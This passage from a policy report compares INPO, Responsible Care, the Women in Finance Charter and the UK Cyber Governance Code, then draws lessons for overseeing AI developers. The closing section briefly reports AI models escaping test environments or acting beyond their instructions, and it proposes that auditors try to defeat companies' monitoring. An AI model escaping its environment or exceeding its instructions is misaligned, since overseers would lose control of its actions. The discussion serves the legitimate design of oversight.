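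Insurance premiums added a financial incentive to the peer pressure. The utilities insured their plants through a company they owned jointly, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which could see INPO's grades and charged better-rated sites lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and none had ever tried.

INPO also had the backing of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It met the NRC four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees had been sleeping on duty. INPO tried more inspections, meetings and letters, but the plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut down in 1987. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned Philadelphia Electric's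 plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs. After that, according to the Deepwater Horizon commission, everyone in the industry knew that INPO had power. But INPO's own efforts had failed for more than two years before the NRC stepped in.

The best-known study of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that an accident at any one of them would hurt them all. According to King and Lenox, Rees considered INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, but noted its advantages over Responsible Care. INPO dealt with fewer companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

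A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60% of the time. By the late 2000s they ran more than 90% of the time, with fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. Fewer stoppages don't necessarily mean that a reactor is safer. It is also hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because every utility with a reactor joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this as a general problem in concentrated industries. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and owners had a commercial reason to keep reactors running.

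INPO's recent figures have the same weakness, because they come from its own monitoring, which its members pay for. In Gallier (2026), *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, an INPO executive says that nearly 70% of stations need only its lightest level of monitoring, and that the industry has beaten its yearly targets for reducing events that could lead to something worse. INPO also teaches company directors through a business school. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has questioned whether inspectors paid by the industry can be impartial. Devanney, a blogger, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that INPO ignores costs and that the big utilities that control it have little reason to welcome new competitors.

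### The Women in Finance Charter

Britain's Treasury launched the Women in Finance Charter in March 2016 to bring more women into senior management at banks, insurers and other financial companies. A company that signs makes one senior executive accountable for progress, sets its own targets and publishes its results every year. It also states an intention to link senior executives' pay to the targets. Although the Charter isn't about safety, it combines several measures that people have proposed for AI developers, and its result can be measured by counting the women in senior management.

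In 2025, women held 37% of senior management jobs at signatories of HM Treasury's Women in Finance Charter, up from 29% when the Charter began, according to *Celebrating ten years of Women in Finance Charter* by ICAEW, an accountants' professional body. About half of the signatories had targets due in 2025. Chinwala, Barrow and Singhal (2026) found in *HM Treasury Women in Finance Charter* that only 58% of these signatories met them.

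Companies missed these targets even though they had set them themselves. By contrast, executives at large American companies hardly ever miss all of the social and environmental targets in their pay plans, so companies may find it harder to set an easy target when it is public and has a deadline. Some signatories had also been too optimistic, which became clear once their deadlines arrived and they could no longer describe themselves as on track. HM Treasury's *Women in Finance Annual Review (April 2025)* (2025) counted 80% of signatories as having met their targets or being on track, but a year later HM Treasury (2026) put the figure at 71%.

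None of this shows that the Charter caused the increase. HM Treasury (2025) observes that the average has risen by about one percentage point a year since the launch. It rose at the same rate in 2025, despite the deadlines. If accountability and pay had become stronger incentives as the deadlines approached, one might have expected faster progress. Large British companies outside finance also appointed more women to senior jobs in these years, under a separate voluntary scheme. Companies that were already improving also had more reason to sign.

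The group of signatories has also changed. In June 2025 there were about 450, employing about 1.3 million people, whereas HM Treasury (2026) counted more than 400, employing about 1.1 million. Suppose eight companies each have 38% women in senior jobs and two have 28%, for an average of 36%. If the two leave, the average rises to 38%, although no company has promoted anyone. It is unclear whether something like this happened, but a few departures would be enough to raise the average by one point.

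HM Treasury's *The 10 Year Review of the Women in Finance Charter* asked signatories about the effects of each of the four commitments. Their opinions may help explain how the Charter works inside a company, but they can't show what would have happened without it. A better test would follow similar financial companies that did and didn't sign, starting several years before 2016. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the pay commitment from that of naming an executive, because signatories adopt both together.

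### A code written for directors

The UK government published the Cyber Governance Code of Practice in April 2025. The code is written for directors of medium-sized and large organisations, whereas most security guidance is written for technical staff. It covers risk management, strategy, people, incident planning, and oversight. Under the code, directors should decide which executives and non-executive directors are responsible for cyber risk, get a formal report at least every quarter, and make sure the company tests its plan for responding to an attack at least once a year.

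A director who has read the Code can ask when the company last tested its plan and expect a date in reply. But companies don't have to report the answer to the government, and the Code carries no penalty or ranking of its own. After damaging cyber attacks on Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Jaguar Land Rover, ministers wrote to the chairs and chief executives of the 350 largest listed companies in October 2025 and urged them to use the Code. The letter shows that the government was trying to get boards' attention, but it doesn't show whether the government succeeded.

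No published study appears to have measured whether boards follow the Code or whether doing so prevents attacks. The government's 2025 survey of cyber breaches provides a baseline, because its interviews took place before the Code was published. It found that 27% of businesses had a board member responsible for cybersecurity, down from 38% in 2021. If that figure rises, researchers will still have to separate the Code's influence from that of the attacks, which frightened many directors who had probably never heard of the Code.

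### The four codes compared

| | Responsible Care | INPO | Women in Finance Charter | Cyber Governance Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named responsibility | The chief executive signs a yearly self-assessment | The chief executive answers for each site's grade | One senior executive is accountable | Directors decide who is responsible |
| Outside checking | None required at first; certification of management systems from 2005 | Inspectors from INPO and other utilities; separate checks by the regulator | Yearly public review of companies' own figures | None required |
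| Peer comparison | Informal pressure at meetings | Grades read out to all chief executives | Published targets and results | None |
| Credible sanction | Expulsion, in theory | Higher premiums, lost insurance, a shutdown by the regulator | Embarrassment; sometimes lower pay | None of its own |
| Measured result | No reduction in pollution; probably fewer accidents | Large improvement, cause uncertain | Steady rise, perhaps no faster than without it | Not yet known |

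INPO is strong on all four features, so its record can't show which mattered most. Responsible Care is more informative because a chief executive's signature and, later, an outside certificate were not enough to make its members cut pollution faster.

### What AI developers could copy

Only twelve AI companies have frameworks, so their chief executives could hold a meeting like INPO's. Each company in a small industry also has a stronger reason to prevent accidents, because it bears a larger share of the losses. Suppose a serious accident would cost the industry $100 billion in lost customers and new restrictions, and one company could reduce the chance of it by two percentage points by spending $300 million. This would reduce the industry's expected losses by $2 billion. A company that bears a quarter of those losses would save $500 million and should pay for the precaution, but one that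 bears 1% would save only $20 million and, if it considers only its own interest, should not.

That reasoning assumes an accident hurts every company. Morris said the utilities knew they would "sink or swim together", but an AI developer may gain customers when a rival gets into trouble. Anthropic completed its record share sale in the same month that California sued OpenAI. A much larger disaster might bring restrictions on every developer. Until one happens, AI executives have less reason than utility executives had to send a rival their best engineers.

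Inspection by peers would be even harder for AI developers. Two-thirds of an INPO team came from member utilities, which mostly used similar reactors and competed little. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic could learn things worth billions of dollars. INPO now has a mild version of this problem. Gallier reports that developers of new reactors want to protect their designs, and that INPO is negotiating confidentiality agreements with some of them before they can talk. AI developers could instead use independent evaluators such as METR, and their chief executives could still hear the grades together. The executives would need legal advice about what else they discussed, because an agreement between competitors to delay their products could break antitrust law.

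INPO's timetable would not work for individual models. Its inspections took five or six weeks and happened every two years, whereas OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after first restricting it. An inspector could instead check controls that outlast any one model, such as whether staff can stop a training run when an alarm goes off. An outsider could test a control such as OpenAI's 30-minute standard for serious alerts several times a year, without warning, whichever model was running.

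Deciding what to count is harder, because nobody can count avoided catastrophes the way a bank counts the women in its senior jobs. INPO partly gets around this by counting lesser events that could have led to serious ones. AI developers could similarly count the times a model escapes a test environment or acts beyond its instructions. OpenAI has reported more than 80 such cases to California, but a company with worse monitoring might report only ten and look safer in a simple ranking. Any comparison should therefore also include a test of how many planted incidents each company detects.

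The record of Responsible Care after 2005 is a warning about the external audits in the White House Accord. If auditors confirm only that a company has monitoring, a committee and a procedure for fixing problems, they may give directors a clean report without any models becoming safer. The Accord also calls for auditors to assess whether the controls work. If auditors tried to defeat the monitoring and told the board their success rate, directors could ask for an updated figure three months later. It would also help if the company followed the Charter's simplest idea and published a target for that rate, with a date and the name of the executive responsible. Linking executives' pay to the target would be riskier, because they might then prefer an easier test.

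An industry that compares its members' safety also has to choose who runs the comparison. The Deepwater Horizon commission wanted the oil industry to keep its safety institute separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which had spent years lobbying against stricter rules. For the same reason, the Frontier Model Forum, as the developers' own association, would be a poor choice to grade its members. The commission also suggested that companies could report their scores to their boards and insurers, which would give directors information that INPO shares only with chief executives, at a private meeting.

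INPO's sanctions would be the most difficult part to borrow. Insurers have little experience of losses from advanced AI on which to base a premium, and a developer could choose to go without cover. American AI developers also need no operating licence that a regulator could suspend, so an executive could explain a bad grade to their peers and still launch the model. At Peach Bottom, INPO's inspectors could take their complaints to an agency with the power to close the plant. To show what can happen when a regulator steps back, the commission cites a voluntary programme under which the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks from 2004. The SEC ended the programme four years later, after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated the danger of falling house prices.
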